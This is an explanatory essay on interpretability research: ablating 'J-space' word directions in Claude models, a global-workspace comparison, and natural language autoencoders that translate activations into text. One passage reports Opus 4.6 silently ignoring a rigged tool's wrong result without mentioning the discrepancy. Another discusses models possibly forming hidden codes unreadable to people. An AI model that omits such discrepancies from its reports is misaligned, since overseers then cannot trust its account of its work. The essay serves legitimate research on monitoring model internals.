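Models sometimes describe what it is like to be them. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness, then removed the ten most active word directions in the first third of the layers where the lens gives meaningful lists of words. Before the removal, "thinking" was among the top ten words in 58% of the places examined, and "feeling" in 17%. Afterward, the models still wrote coherently about their own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style with much less language about feeling. Other changes of the same size had little effect.

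Removing the J-space directions changed the models' descriptions of other people in the same way as their descriptions of themselves. Asked to imagine someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years, a model without those directions wrote something closer to a log of events. The directions seem to support writing about experience in general, whoever it is attributed to. So although the change in the models' self-descriptions could suggest that they had been describing something real in the J-space, which the removal took away, it doesn't show whether those descriptions were true.

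### How close is this to the human workspace?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the leading account of how the brain implements a global workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the J-space findings a landmark in consciousness research. They are sympathetic readers, since the work applies their theory. They also discussed it with the Anthropic team while it was in progress, and some of the experiments respond to their questions.

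In people, a faint stimulus at the threshold of awareness tends to produce either a sudden, widespread burst of brain activity, called ignition, or very little activity. To look for an equivalent in a language model, the Anthropic researchers blended the inputs for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation was a blend in about the same proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to the activation for one country or the other. This is also roughly where the lens begins to show meaningful words.

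Dehaene and Naccache also describe a test of self-control. The model read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model apparently needed the direction in those layers to withhold the word, but not to say it.

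Dehaene and Naccache list substantial differences between the brain and the model. The brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The human workspace probably relies on specialized cells with long-range connections, but the J-space shares its units with everything else in the model. A model can also attend to any earlier position in the text, while people lose most of what they were thinking moments ago. Claude has no body, and conversations don't change its weights, so they doubt that it has any sense of being a continuous self.

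They think that a complete account of how conscious information is processed will leave no mystery about experience, though many philosophers disagree. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether their findings bear on felt experience. The comparison is useful for judging the accuracy of self-reports in a more modest way, because in both people and models a good deal of information guides behavior but cannot be reported.

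### What the lens leaves out

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token of their own. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. The model may also represent some concepts along directions that match no single token. The lens could miss these even if the model could describe them in a sentence. The model may therefore be able to put into words some of the 90% of variance outside the J-space. The researchers have begun to develop versions of the lens that handle longer phrases.

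The readout is also an unordered list, so it would be much the same for "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". If the model represents who is chasing whom, the lens doesn't show it. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or content they don't recognize. The lens is also an approximation, since it replaces all the later layers with one table of average effects. The noise in the early layers might mean that nothing there can be put into words yet, or only that the approximation is poor so far from the output.

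For these reasons, the 10% is only the share of the variance that a few single-word directions account for, not an upper limit on what a model could put into words.

### Turning an activation into English and back

A sentence can express relations and phrases that a list of words can't. Several groups have trained language models, called activation oracles, to read activations and answer questions about them, such as which language a text is in. Training one requires questions whose answers the researchers already know, and the question may give the oracle enough information to guess the answer without reading the activations. In one set of tests, simply rewording the questions changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10%, and the oracles sometimes made up confident answers.

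Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for known answers. They used two altered copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it, up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the loss

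L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, R(z) is the rebuilt activation, and the double bars stand for length. The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. The researchers convert it into a score, the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the squared distance is 10 when the reconstructor always guesses the average and 3 when it uses the text, the score is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

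The method reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8 with Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The loss does not require the text to be readable, so the two copies could have developed a code that people can't read. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The scores fell only slightly when they later rephrased the verbalizer's texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the texts' meaning rather than in a hidden pattern of wording.

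Editing the verbalizer's text can also change the model's behavior. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbalizer's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited text, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

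### What a score of 0.7 leaves open

The score is a share of squared distance. At a score of 0.7, the typical distance between the rebuilt activation and the original is √0.3, or about 55%, of what it would be if every guess were the average activation. This means the typical distance has shrunk by about 45%, not 70%. The score also doesn't measure what share of the facts in the activation the text covers.

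The score also doesn't show whether the missing 30% matters. The J-space part of an activation holds under 10% of the variance but has a large influence on what the model reports. A description could leave out something equally influential and still score 0.9.

Much of what the text captures may be about the input. For the first stage of training, Claude Opus 4.5 read the original texts, without seeing any activations, and wrote down what a language model would probably need to predict the next word. Training on those summaries alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, about half of what the method eventually reached.

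The reconstructor also supplies information that the description leaves out. If someone describes a photograph as "the Eiffel Tower at dusk", a painter who knows Paris can produce something quite like it, though the description doesn't mention the shape of the tower or the color of the sky. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers, which already turn text into activations of this kind. Given a description of a passage as a formal history of a Korean dynasty, it can fill in much of the grammar and style typical of such a passage.

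A description can recover 60 to 80% of the variance, while word directions account for less than 10%, because the verbalizer can combine hundreds of tokens into sentences and the reconstructor can fill in details that typically accompany those described. The Jacobian lens only adds up about 25 fixed directions. In the extreme case, the verbalizer could quote the input, and the reconstructor could approximate the internal state by running its layers on the quotation. The 500-token limit prevents the verbalizer from quoting longer texts in full, but it does sometimes quote parts of them.

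Even a perfect score would apply to a state, not a process. The researchers usually chose one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the verbalizer describes one position in that layer at a time. An account of how the model added two numbers would have to explain how each of several states led to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method can't currently show which algorithms a model uses.

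Descriptions of states can still suggest what the process was. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer was 491 and required it to use a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. Confirming this required an attribution graph, the kind of diagram researchers had made for 36 + 59, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem.

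### Invented details

The verbalizer's descriptions also contain invented details. One description of a text about Korean historical records wrongly stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. When the researchers checked claims from many descriptions against the original texts, a substantial share were false. That share stayed about the same throughout training, even as the scores rose.

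Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. A claim was also more likely to be true if the verbalizer repeated it at several neighboring positions. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single statements.

Those checks cover only what the verbalizer says about the input, which anyone can look up. A description would be useful as an account of the model's processing if it correctly said what the model is planning or has worked out, but there is usually nothing to check those claims against. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer them from the topic without finding them in the activation, just as a person who read the line about the carrot might guess that a rabbit was coming. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge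 that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all the tests they used to track how informative the descriptions were. Those tests can therefore show that the descriptions improve with training, but not that they contain anything a reader of the prompt couldn't work out.

### Finding a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is part of the scoring method. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify it, which need not include what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two halves. The first is that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first half is enough to identify the state, the score would be the same even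 if the second were false or missing.

Suppose the verbalizer wrote that the model had just added 36 and 59, carried the 1, and was about to answer 95. The reconstructor might rebuild the activation very well from the two numbers and the answer, even if the model had instead combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5. Training would favor a description of the true method only if its wording happened to bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

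Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from the descriptions degraded the rebuilt activations more than deleting false ones did, which seems to count against this argument. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims close to the subject of the text also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness to the subject and not on truth. They add that the deleted claims were all about the input, so nobody has tested claims about what the model was doing.

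The interpretation of the editing experiments is more debatable. In one of these, Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the verbalizer's texts to say that even numbers were penalized and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text had captured a belief the model held before it chose. Šekrst and Geld answer that the state could just as well be a representation of the instructions or a leaning toward certain outputs, since changing either could have the same effect.

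Šekrst and Geld are right that the experiment doesn't single out a belief. But it tests more than whether the text can locate a state, because the edit was expected to change behavior in a particular way, and it did. They accept that interventions can provide this kind of test, but object to treating a high score as a substitute for one. Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments, and it leaves open how often descriptions with high scores misstate what an activation does.

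### Whose account is it?

A verbalizer's description meets part of the causal condition for a faithful report. The verbalizer's only input besides a fixed prompt is the activation, so a different activation generally produces a different text. Unlike a model that explains its own answer, the verbalizer isn't given the question or the answer. Its claims may still come from what it learned about similar texts, as the Korean chronicle apparently did.

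The description may not be the model's own. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model, but it gained the ability to describe activations through training. An untrained copy produced nonsense when it received an activation in place of a word. The original model neither writes nor reads the description, and might give a quite different answer if asked directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count this separation as an advantage, because the verbalizer might describe a state honestly when the model would not.

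The Jacobian lens lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, and swapping those words changes the model's answers. The lists are not themselves reports, but they are better evidence of what the model can report by itself than the verbalizer's output, which shows what a trained interpreter can express on the model's behalf.

Developers could run a verbalizer alongside a model and show users the verbalizer's text when they ask for an explanation. The combined system would then describe itself, much as MYCIN did with its separate explanation routines. But MYCIN's programmers could check those routines against the interpreter's code. The verbalizer learned to translate from examples, and its training never compared a sentence about the model's processing with the processing itself.
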